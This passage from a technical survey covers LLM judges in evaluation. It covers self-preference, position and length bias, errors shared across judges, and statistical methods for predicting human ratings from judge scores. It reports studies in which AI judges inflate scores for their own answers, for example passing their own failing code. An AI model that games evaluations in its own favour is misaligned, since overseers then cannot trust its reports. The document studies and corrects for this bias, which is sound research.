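| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Qwen gives itself 8.02, tied for first place, although the panel as a whole ranks it last. Zhu and colleagues consider this consistent with self-preference. One way to check is to hide the 8.02 and predict it from the other 24 cells.

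The additive prediction of Qwen's score for itself uses three averages. Qwen gives the other four models 7.940 on average, the other four judges give Qwen 6.908, and those four judges give the other four models 8.624. The prediction is 7.940 + 6.908 − 8.624 = 6.22, and Qwen's actual score for itself is 1.80 points higher.

But Qwen gives everyone nearly the same score. Its scores for the other four models span only 0.15 points, while the other judges' averages for those models run from 7.86 to 8.94. A straight line fitted to these four models has a slope of 0.092, which means that a model one point better in the eyes of the other judges gets only 0.09 points more from Qwen. The additive model assumes a slope of 1. With the fitted slope, the prediction becomes

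7.940 + 0.092 × (6.908 − 8.624) = 7.78,

and the gap shrinks to 0.24. Most of the apparent self-preference may therefore be scale compression. Qwen would overrate any weak model, and it happens to be the weakest one in the table.

Four points are very few for this argument, and Llama alone accounts for 74% of the squared spread that determines the slope, because the other three models' averages lie within 0.16 points of one another. The prediction also extends the line almost a point below Llama, to a quality level at which Qwen judged no other model. If Qwen overlooks moderate flaws but penalises severe ones, the line should bend downwards there, and the true self-preference is larger than 0.24. Even if the line is straight, the 95% prediction interval is 7.78 ± 0.52, which is compatible with no self-preference or a moderate amount. On MindEval, the same two calculations for Qwen give a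 gap of +1.01 with the additive model and −0.43 with the fitted slope. The negative gap would mean that Qwen underrates itself.

The calculation can be repeated for each judge on MT-Bench:

| Judge | Fitted slope | Gap, additive model | Gap, fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.09 | 1.80 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.38 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.87 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
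| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.89 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

With the additive model, all five judges seem to favour themselves. The two weakest compress the scale, which raises the scores of weak models, including their own. The three strongest stretch it, which raises the scores of strong models, including their own. Allowing for these differences in scale removes most of the gap between actual and predicted self-scores for every judge except GPT-5.2. Its prediction needs no extrapolation, and its gap of 0.79 lies outside the 95% prediction interval of ±0.62.

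The result doesn't hold on MindEval, where GPT-5.2's gap with a fitted slope is 0.14 points on a five-point scale and Claude's is 1.12.

### Self-preference in other studies

Differences in quality can distort measures of self-preference even more directly. In *Who Judges Matters*, judges compared answers in pairs, with a win counting as 1 and a tie as 0.5. The Qwen and Yi judges each scored their own family 0.076 higher on average than the other judges did. But when each judge's average for its own family is compared with its average for the other families, Qwen looks strongly biased (0.620 against 0.460) and Yi looks unbiased (0.497 against 0.501). This is because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly, at 0.544, and Yi's poorly, at 0.421. Comparing different judges on the same answerer removes the effect of quality, but not that of compression or stretching, so part of each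 0.076 difference could have the same explanation as Qwen's 1.80 points.

A judge may also pick its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell that it is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 32.9% chance of winning, 4.7 percentage points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. On MMLU, however, Qwen2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers over other models' by 19.3 points.

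Clear criteria don't remove self-preference bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether code passed particular tests, which a program could check. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. Among answers that were similarly hard to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 at three of four difficulty levels, and zero at the easiest.

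On the medical benchmark HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues subtracted each judge's average leniency and compared what remained with a majority vote of five judges. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9, while the Llama models showed no strong self-preference. Compression probably contributes to the Gemma figure, because six other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, and underrated GPT-5, by 3 to 8.

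Self-preference can also be negative. After controlling for answer quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) compared 20 models on pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers, nine the other answer, and three were close to neutral. Two LLM judges decided which answers were equally good, so any bias they share could affect the result. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of AI agents that respond to computer break-ins, the three judges differed in strictness but showed little self-preference, and 98% of the checkpoint scores were within one point of a human expert's.

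Authorship labels can also change a judge's scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story constraints, which carry no trace of anyone's writing style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once quality and severity were controlled for. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. A model that sees author labels should therefore be treated as a different judge from the same model scoring blind, with its scores in a separate column.

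Given this variety, the sample should include each judge's scores for its own and related models, so that the completion model can estimate the answerer × judge term for those pairs instead of assuming a fixed self-preference bonus.

### Position and length

A table of pairwise results usually doesn't show which answer came first. In Anand's pairwise test, 12 answerers were compared with the baseline on 24 questions, in both orders. On average, an answerer won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons. The advantage also varied between answerers, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so it doesn't cancel when answerers are compared. With so few questions, some of this variation is probably chance.

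If the answerer's answer always comes first, the extra wins become part of the answerer effect, and completion reproduces them. Agreement between judges doesn't reveal this bias. With the answerer always first, the ceiling on a single judge's reliability was 0.996, slightly higher than the 0.986 mentioned earlier, which averages the two orders.

If the order is random and nobody records it, position adds noise instead. Recording it lets the evaluator treat each judge as two judges, one for each order. Running both orders and averaging the verdicts cancels a constant position advantage but can discard information. In *Who Judges Matters*, 55.4% of the pairs got a different winner when the answers swapped places, and averaging turned all of them into ties. A judge that chose at random would reverse itself only half the time, so random indecision can't explain the higher rate.

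Unlike position, length is a property of the answer, so it affects every judge that scores the answer and prefers longer ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found this preference in three of four judges, but not in Skywork. A factor that multiplies an answer's length by the judge's preference for length can capture this, just as one could for missing citations. But if only Skywork has scored a long answer, that score includes no bonus for length, so completion would predict the other judges' scores too low unless the answerer's other answers are also long.

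### Bias that all judges share

A bias that all judges share does not make them disagree, so it does not appear in the judge effects or the interactions with judges. If every judge adds half a point to a model's answers for neat formatting, the model's answerer effect is half a point too high. The question × answerer term for an answer is too high if every judge misses the same plausible mistake in it.

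Watanabe and Sun's tables are an extreme case because GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers and also judged them. Any self-preference common to all the personas would raise scores across the whole table, so comparing cells could not reveal it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that a panel of nine varied models was worth only about two independent judges. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong.

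A completion method would do extremely well on those 319 pairs, because any one judge's hidden label can be predicted perfectly from the other eight, even in the 29 cases where all nine judges are wrong.

The paper compares the panel with nine hypothetical judges that have the same individual error rates but err independently. Combining the votes by estimating each judge's error pattern, or by weighting judges by their known accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The paper covers only classification and pairwise preference, and judges' errors may be less correlated when they grade longer work. Human annotators also disagreed on some of the sentence pairs, so the majority label isn't always clearly correct.

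Judges with very different designs can still share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, which output probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Shared errors could explain this, but so could noisy human labels. As stronger evidence, the LLM judges repeated 96.0% of the most confident errors made by the decision model Jev, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent.

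Shared errors can also lean in one direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges and a clinician decided whether 50 answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. GPT-5.5 was more lenient than the clinician in 16 cases and stricter in one, and the other three judges also erred mostly towards leniency. This clinician was the stricter of two who agreed only moderately with each other, so the judges' apparent leniency depends on which clinician they are compared with.

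### Two worlds with the same scores

No analysis can find shared bias from the scores alone without further assumptions, as the following table shows. Answerer 1 writes long answers and the other two write short ones.

| Answerer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | True quality, world A | True quality, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (long answers) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 (short answers) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
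| 3 (short answers) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In world A, judges 1 and 3 are accurate and judge 2 is one point too strict. In world B, the judges score short answers the same way as in world A, but all three add two points to long answers. The scores are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only scores gives the same result in both. Answerer 1's true quality differs by two points between the worlds, so the method is off by at least one point in one of them. It also ranks answerer 1 wrongly in one of them. Adding questions, adding judges with the same bias or using a better completion method would not fix these errors.

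Knowing the lengths doesn't settle the matter either. In both worlds long answers get higher scores, but in world A they deserve them.

*CARE* (2026) nevertheless tries to separate quality from influences that affect all judges, such as length and formality, without human labels, by assuming a particular structure for how quality and these influences produce the scores. This assumption in effect rules out one of the two worlds. If it is correct, the method can reduce shared bias, but the scores can't be used to check it because they are identical in both worlds. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) similarly notes that models may agree because each reasoned well, because they were trained on the same benchmark questions, or because their training had a common source.

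Real data includes a case close to the two worlds. SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries, has ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Both groups' average ratings were reliable, so noise among the raters doesn't explain the difference. The judge's scores are a fair guide to the experts' view of quality but nearly useless as a guide to the crowdworkers', and it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which group matters.

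The argument applies only to bias that the judges share. If judge 3 in the table gave no bonus for length in world B, it would give answerer 1 a 2 instead of a 4, and the disagreement would be visible. Severity, compression and self-preference also show up as differences between judges.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows that disagreement between judges can prove that at least one of them falls short of a required accuracy, even without human labels. Suppose two judges mark the same 100 answers as correct or incorrect and disagree on 30. Exactly one judge is wrong in each of those 30 cases, so at least one judge made 15 or more errors. If the evaluator requires 90% accuracy from every judge, at least one has failed. Pombal and colleagues reduced self-preference on a test of instruction-following by dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed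 most.

The proof doesn't identify which judge failed. If the two judges agree on all 100 answers, there is no alarm, even if both are wrong about every one.

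## Predicting human ratings from biased judges

A few human ratings can reveal an error that all the judges share. In the example with two worlds, people would give the long answers about 4 points in world A and about 2 in world B, so a few ratings would show which world we are in. Having people rate every answer would defeat the purpose of using LLM judges, so the alternative is to collect a few human ratings and use the judges' scores to predict the rest.

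### Humans as one more judge

Human ratings can form their own slice of the score tensor, as each judge's scores do, but that slice is almost empty. If four models answer each question and people rate a random tenth of the answers, about two thirds of the questions have no human rating at all. LLM judges can fill their own slices cheaply, and their scores show how questions and answers differ. The human ratings are then needed only to learn which of those differences people care about.

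Judges' scores can predict human ratings even if no judge agrees with people. Suppose judge 1's score is the answer's quality plus a bonus for length, and judge 2 gives twice the bonus. An answer with a quality of 3 and a bonus of 1 gets a 4 from judge 1 and a 5 from judge 2. Doubling judge 1's score and subtracting judge 2's gives 2 × 4 − 5 = 3, which is the quality. A regression fitted to some human ratings can find these weights of 2 and −1.

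But the two judges' length bonuses must differ enough. If judge 2's bonus is only 1.1 times judge 1's, the weights become 11 and −10, and independent noise in the two scores grows by a factor of about 15, compared with 2.2 before. If the judges are exact copies, no weighting of their scores can separate quality from length.

The method assumes that whatever affects human ratings also affects the scores of at least some judges. Suppose people check whether an answer's citations exist and no judge does. Two answers to a question read equally well, but one cites sources that don't exist. Each judge gives both answers the same score, while people rate them 4 and 1. A model whose only inputs are the judges' scores predicts the same rating for both, so it is off by at least 1.5 points on one of them. Adding a judge that looks up citations would help, but collecting more human ratings of other answers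 would not.

### The model and its two stages

Maia Polo and colleagues give each combination of question, answerer and rater a hidden value Ψ, which represents how good the rater considers the answer. The values follow the CP form, so each is a sum of ten products u_k(q) × v_k(a) × w_k(j).

Raters use different scales, so the model gives each rater its own cutoffs β_k, which turn Ψ into a probability for each grade. The log-odds of a score of at least k are Ψ − β_k, as in *AGORA* but with Ψ in place of αθ. With three grades, cutoffs of −1 and 1, and a Ψ of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.18 for the lowest grade, 0.44 for the middle one and 0.38 for the highest. In a pairwise comparison, the difference between the two answers' Ψ values replaces Ψ, so one model can combine five-point grades, checklists and pairwise verdicts. A strict judge has high cutoffs, and a judge that favours the first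 answer has shifted ones, so neither bias has to distort the factors.

The fit has two stages:

1. Using only the LLM judges' scores, find the question and answerer factors, the judges' weights and the judges' cutoffs that make those scores most probable. Repeat from several random starts and keep the best fit.
2. Freeze the question and answerer factors. Each answer now has ten known features, x_k = u_k(q) × v_k(a). Use the human ratings to estimate only the ten human weights and the human cutoffs.

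The second stage is a standard regression for ordered grades and normally has a single solution. With five grades, it estimates 14 numbers, including four cutoffs. On a benchmark with 695 questions, four answerers and 15 judges, the first stage estimates more than 7,000 numbers.

An optional third stage adjusts all the parameters to the human ratings. It helps most when each question has several human ratings, but it invalidates the confidence intervals.

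Those intervals come from the uncertainty in the human weights. For an answer with features x, the 95% interval is

Ψ ± 1.96 × √(xᵀΣx / n),

where n is the number of human ratings and Σ / n is the estimated covariance matrix of the weights. Take a model with two factors whose human weights are 1.2 and 0.5, with independent standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4. An answer with features 1 and 0.5 has an estimated Ψ of 1.45 and a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36, so the interval is 1.45 ± 0.71. It describes the hidden value on the log-odds scale. An individual person's rating varies more.

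### What a tenth of the human ratings showed

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Material | Human ratings | Answerers | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko | Images generated from about 1,000 text prompts | About 18,000 pairwise | 4 | 8 |
| BigGen Bench | Answers to 695 text prompts | 2,780 grades from 1 to 5 | 4 | 15 |
| LMArena | Answers to visitors' questions | Nearly 5,000 pairwise | 10 | 24 |

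BigGen Bench's judges come from several model families. All the judges for Gecko and LMArena are Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with different personas and criteria. Half compare two outputs, and the other half check one output against a list of requirements. Each of these judges scored every input eight times.

The test hid some of the human ratings and measured the cross-entropy loss on them, the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the actual rating. The three main baselines were all fitted to human ratings alone. One gives each answerer a single ability for all prompts. Another gives each prompt its own factors. The third, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, represents prompts with the output of a language model and ran only on LMArena. Over 30 random splits, the method with judges had a lower average loss than these baselines on all three benchmarks. On Gecko, the baseline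 with separate factors for each prompt also did well once it had enough human ratings, because Gecko has many per prompt.

These results show that the judges' scores help, but they don't show that a tensor model is the best way to use them. A simpler alternative is to regress the human rating on all the judges' average scores for the same answer. Maia Polo and colleagues include this regression in their further comparisons and say that, overall, their method matches or improves on strong baselines.

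A tenth of the human ratings was enough to tell answerers apart within narrow categories. That is fewer than two ratings per prompt on Gecko and fewer than one for every two prompts on BigGen Bench. On Gecko's "additive" prompts, which involve counting objects, Imagen was significantly worse than SDXL, another image generator. On one set of compositional prompts, neither was significantly better. The additive category has only 11 prompts, so only about 20 human ratings came from the category itself. The rest of the evidence came from ratings of other prompts, through the shared human weights.

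To estimate a category, the method replaces the factors of a single prompt with the direction that best summarises the factors of all the prompts in that category. This works best when the prompts require similar skills, but the 100 landmark prompts on Gecko, for example, require few of the same skills.

Results for single prompts need more caution. Using all the LMArena votes, Maia Polo and colleagues found Llama 3.3 70B significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 7.8% of prompts, with no clear difference on another 25%. Even if the two models were equally good everywhere, 95% intervals would favour Llama on about 2.5% of prompts by chance. Most of these prompts also had no votes comparing the two models, so the comparison depends heavily on the factor model.

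The method can also estimate human ratings for a new answerer that no person has rated. It fits the new answerer's factors to the judges' scores and applies the existing human weights. When Maia Polo and colleagues hid all the human ratings of one answerer at a time, the predicted averages and win rates were close to the real ones. BigGen Bench and Gecko have only four answerers each for this test. The test also can't show how well the method would work for a model trained to please LLM judges in a way that none of the earlier answerers did.

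### Diverse judges can share a bias

Maia Polo and colleagues simulated panels of 20 judges to test how much shared bias the method tolerates. Each judge's taste is represented by a list of ten weights, as is human taste. The angle between the two lists measures how far the judge's taste is from people's. An angle of 0° means the same taste, 90° an unrelated one and 180° the opposite. All the judges in a panel had the same angle and leaned in a common direction, but some panels were made up of near-copies and others of nearly independent judges, with a range in between.

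At every angle, including 180°, diverse panels recovered the human ratings as well as a reference panel of independent judges. The error grew only when the judges were near-copies and their angle was between 45° and 135°. At 90°, with 400 human ratings, the error was about twice the reference panel's. Near-copies at 180° did not increase the error because their taste is exactly the human taste with the sign reversed, which the second stage can undo.

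Kruskal's theorem, which gives a condition for the CP form to be unique, helps to explain this. Each mode has a number k, the largest number such that every set of k factors in that mode is linearly independent. If the three values of k add up to at least 2L + 2, where L is the number of factors, the scores determine each factor separately. With ten factors, the sum must be at least 22 to meet this condition. The simulated questions and answerers can contribute ten each, so the judges must contribute at least two. Judges that are exact copies of each other contribute only one. Near-copies can formally meet the condition, but noise then hides the small differences between them.

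Once the factors are separate, the human weights can combine them in a way that no judge does. However, every factor that mattered to the simulated people also affected the simulated judges' scores, so the simulation doesn't cover cases like the invented citations.

With real judges, the first few added to the panel reduced prediction error the most, and later ones helped less. When a panel is both redundant and poorly aligned with human ratings, Maia Polo and colleagues recommend adding judges with different criteria.

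### Why the intervals can be too narrow

The confidence interval treats the answers' features as known, although they are first-stage estimates from noisy scores. More human ratings make the human weights more precise but leave the errors in the features unchanged. The interval then narrows around the best prediction from slightly wrong features, and that prediction may differ from the true value.

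In simulations with 500 questions and 500 human ratings, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% to 92% of the time. Coverage improved when the judges scored each answer more often. With 100 questions and 100 human ratings, coverage was 97%. When the program used the true features, coverage stayed between 95% and 97%.

A parametric bootstrap allows for the missing uncertainty. It draws new judge scores and human ratings from the fitted model, repeats both stages, and measures how much the estimates vary over 100 rounds. The resulting intervals were 15% to 24% wider and covered the true value 93% to 99% of the time. Covering every answer in the table at once is harder. With eight scores per judge and answer, the bootstrap intervals did so 90% to 99% of the time in five of six settings, but only 64% of the time in the setting with 500 questions and 500 human ratings.

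Both kinds of interval assume the factor model is right. If it is wrong, a corrected mean that uses random human ratings in place of judge scores still gives a valid average, but not valid individual ratings.

### When the human raters differ

People disagree, so treating them as one rater loses information. *Marformer* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each person a separate slice. Marformer is a neural network that takes any set of known ratings and outputs a probability for each possible value of every missing one. It learns by hiding some known ratings and predicting them from the others, without assumptions about factors or rank.

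Singh and colleagues tested it on LLM-Rubric, which has 225 conversations between people and an AI assistant, scored from 1 to 4 on nine criteria. At most three of the 24 human judges rated each conversation, so about 12.5% of the human cells contain a rating. GPT-4o mini rated everything. For 25 conversations, they hid all 666 human ratings and left only GPT-4o mini's visible. The entries below are log-losses (also called cross-entropy losses).

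| Training conversations | Marformer | Bayesian factor model | Each judge's usual grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.39 | 1.38 |
| 175 | 1.007 | 1.093 | 1.112 |

Guessing uniformly, with a probability of 25% for each of the four grades, gives a loss of 1.386. With ten training conversations, the two simpler methods did no better than this, and Marformer did much worse. With 50, Marformer had a lower loss than the Bayesian model (1.12 compared with 1.20).

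The method in the last column uses only how often each person gave each grade on each criterion, without the conversation. Its loss of 1.112 corresponds to a typical probability of 33% for the correct grade, compared with 37% for Marformer. Most of what any method could predict here therefore came from the raters' habits, and one LLM judge added little information about the conversations.

Marformer also needs far more human ratings than the two-stage method. Fifty conversations contain up to 1,350 ratings, whereas a tenth of BigGen Bench's ratings is 278. Training on hidden ratings assumes that ratings are missing completely at random, which Singh and colleagues did not verify for this dataset.

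*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) models pairwise verdicts. Each human rater has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of reporting A, B or a tie for each possible true verdict. Each LLM judge has a position bias β and sees every pair in both orders. If θ measures the preference for answer A, the log-odds that the judge picks A over B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when B does. Both orders are needed to separate θ from β. For example, log-odds of 3 and −1 give θ = (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5 and β = (3 + 1) / 4 = 1.

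The SummEval news summaries show why it matters which people the predictions are for. Zhang and colleagues hid one rater's verdicts at a time and predicted them from the other raters, GPT-4o mini or both:

| Evidence | Accuracy, experts | Accuracy, crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Other people only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o mini only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| Both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

Adding the LLM judge raised prediction accuracy by 21.6 points for experts and lowered it by 26.6 points for crowdworkers. Both changes arose in training, where GPT-4o mini's verdicts shifted the model's estimate of the true verdict towards the experts and so changed the estimated error rates of all eight people. Using those error rates with human evidence alone produced almost the same accuracies, 67.0% for experts and 43.3% for crowdworkers. This fits Narayanan's finding that a judge's scores on the same summaries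 followed the experts' scores and barely correlated with the crowdworkers'. Using a single human slice for both groups would cause the same problem, so an evaluator should decide whose ratings to predict before collecting any.

BayesJudge's simulations also suggest choosing judges whose position biases cancel. The numbers below are errors in the recovered rater parameters:

| Panel | Error |
|---|---|
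| One judge favouring the second answer | 0.0782 |
| One unbiased judge | 0.1309 |
| One judge favouring the first answer | 0.1608 |
| Two judges with opposite biases | 0.0824 |
| All three judges | 0.0888 |

The pair of judges with opposite biases did slightly better than the three-judge panel, but its lead of 0.006 is weak evidence that the pair is better. Each judge sees both orders, so judges with equally strong but opposite biases should do equally well alone. Their errors differ by 0.083, which suggests that chance could easily account for the pair's much smaller lead. Zhang and colleagues also write that the pair beat every individual judge, but one judge favouring the second answer had a lower error than the pair.

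Real judges may not offer such a balance anyway. On SummEval, all three tested LLMs leaned towards whichever answer came second, and Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second answer in both orders for 794 pairs.

### What judges reveal without human ratings

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, work out when LLM judges can determine the true ranking of answerers without human ratings. This depends on how many grades the scale has.

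With two grades, a judge's acceptance rates rank answerers correctly by their share of good answers if the judge makes errors at the same rates for every answerer and accepts good answers more often than bad ones. But these rates alone don't determine the true shares. Suppose a judge accepts 64% of one answerer's answers and 48% of another's. If it accepts all good answers and a fifth of the bad ones, the true shares are 55% and 35%. If it rejects all bad answers and a fifth of the good ones, they are 80% and 60%.

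Judges may treat their own answers differently from other answers. Vossler and colleagues prove that the two-grade ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four answerers, if each judge treats all other answerers consistently.

With three or more grades, even the ranking can be ambiguous:

| Answerer | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Judge gives 3 | True average if the judge is accurate | True average if it gives half the true 2s a 1 |
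|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 10% | 40% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Y | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Answerer X is better if the judge is accurate, and answerer Y is better if the judge marks down half the mediocre answers. In both cases, the judge treats the two answerers alike, and scoring more questions would give the same percentages.

With three grades, the percentages of 1s, 2s and 3s that the judge gives an answerer can be plotted as a point inside a triangle. Each corner is the judge's typical percentages for answers that truly deserve a 1, a 2 or a 3. The point's position within the triangle determines what share of the answerer's answers truly deserve each grade. Without human ratings the corners are unknown, and many triangles enclose the same points. With two grades the triangle becomes a line segment, and moving its ends doesn't change the order of the points along it.

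Vossler and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can persist with any number of judges and unlimited questions. Very large differences between answerers or prior knowledge about the judges' errors may still settle a ranking. Their Bayesian method expresses such knowledge as probabilities. Varying these probabilities shows how much the ranking depends on the assumptions.

Turning a five-point scale into pass or fail doesn't always work. The judges in world B give long answers a bonus, so their error rates differ between answerers and the two-grade result still doesn't apply. If they pass every answer they give at least 3 points, they pass answerer 1, whose true quality is 2.

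### How many human ratings, and where

The width of the two-stage method's intervals is proportional to 1 / √n, where n is the number of human ratings, so an evaluator can use a pilot to estimate how many ratings are needed. If 100 human ratings give ±0.8, an interval of ±0.4 needs about 400. This rule holds only while the human weights are the main source of uncertainty. After that, more judge scores or more varied judges are likely to help more than further human ratings.

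The number also depends on how flexibly the model combines the judges. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compares simple methods, such as weighted averages, with a table that has a separate prediction for every pattern of verdicts. If seven judges can each answer A, B or tie, the table has 3⁷ = 2,187 cells, whose predictions have to be estimated from human ratings. With seven judges and four datasets, the simple methods had a lower mean squared error in 16 of 20 pairings of dataset and number of labels. The difference was statistically clear in 11 of the 20.

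A table can predict better than the alternatives when the pattern of verdicts matters more than any individual verdict. In simulated data where the correct label depended on six judges jointly, the table's mean squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover the patterns. Zhu and colleagues recommend using separate sets of labels to choose the judges, fit the combination and compare the candidates. They recommend adding flexibility only if it improves predictions on the comparison set.

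The ratings should cover many questions and every existing answerer, not a few questions in depth. If people rate only long answers, the evaluator can't tell how much length matters to them. Random selection usually provides enough variety and lets the evaluator correct averages afterwards. Several ratings of the same answer are useful mainly for measuring disagreement between people or for the optional third stage.

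Some human ratings should stay out of the fit to test its predictions. If prediction errors have a standard deviation of one point, 100 randomly chosen held-out ratings estimate the average error with a standard error of 0.1 points. The held-out ratings can also show what the judges miss. For example, if the largest errors are all on answers with invented citations, the next step is to add a judge that checks citations.
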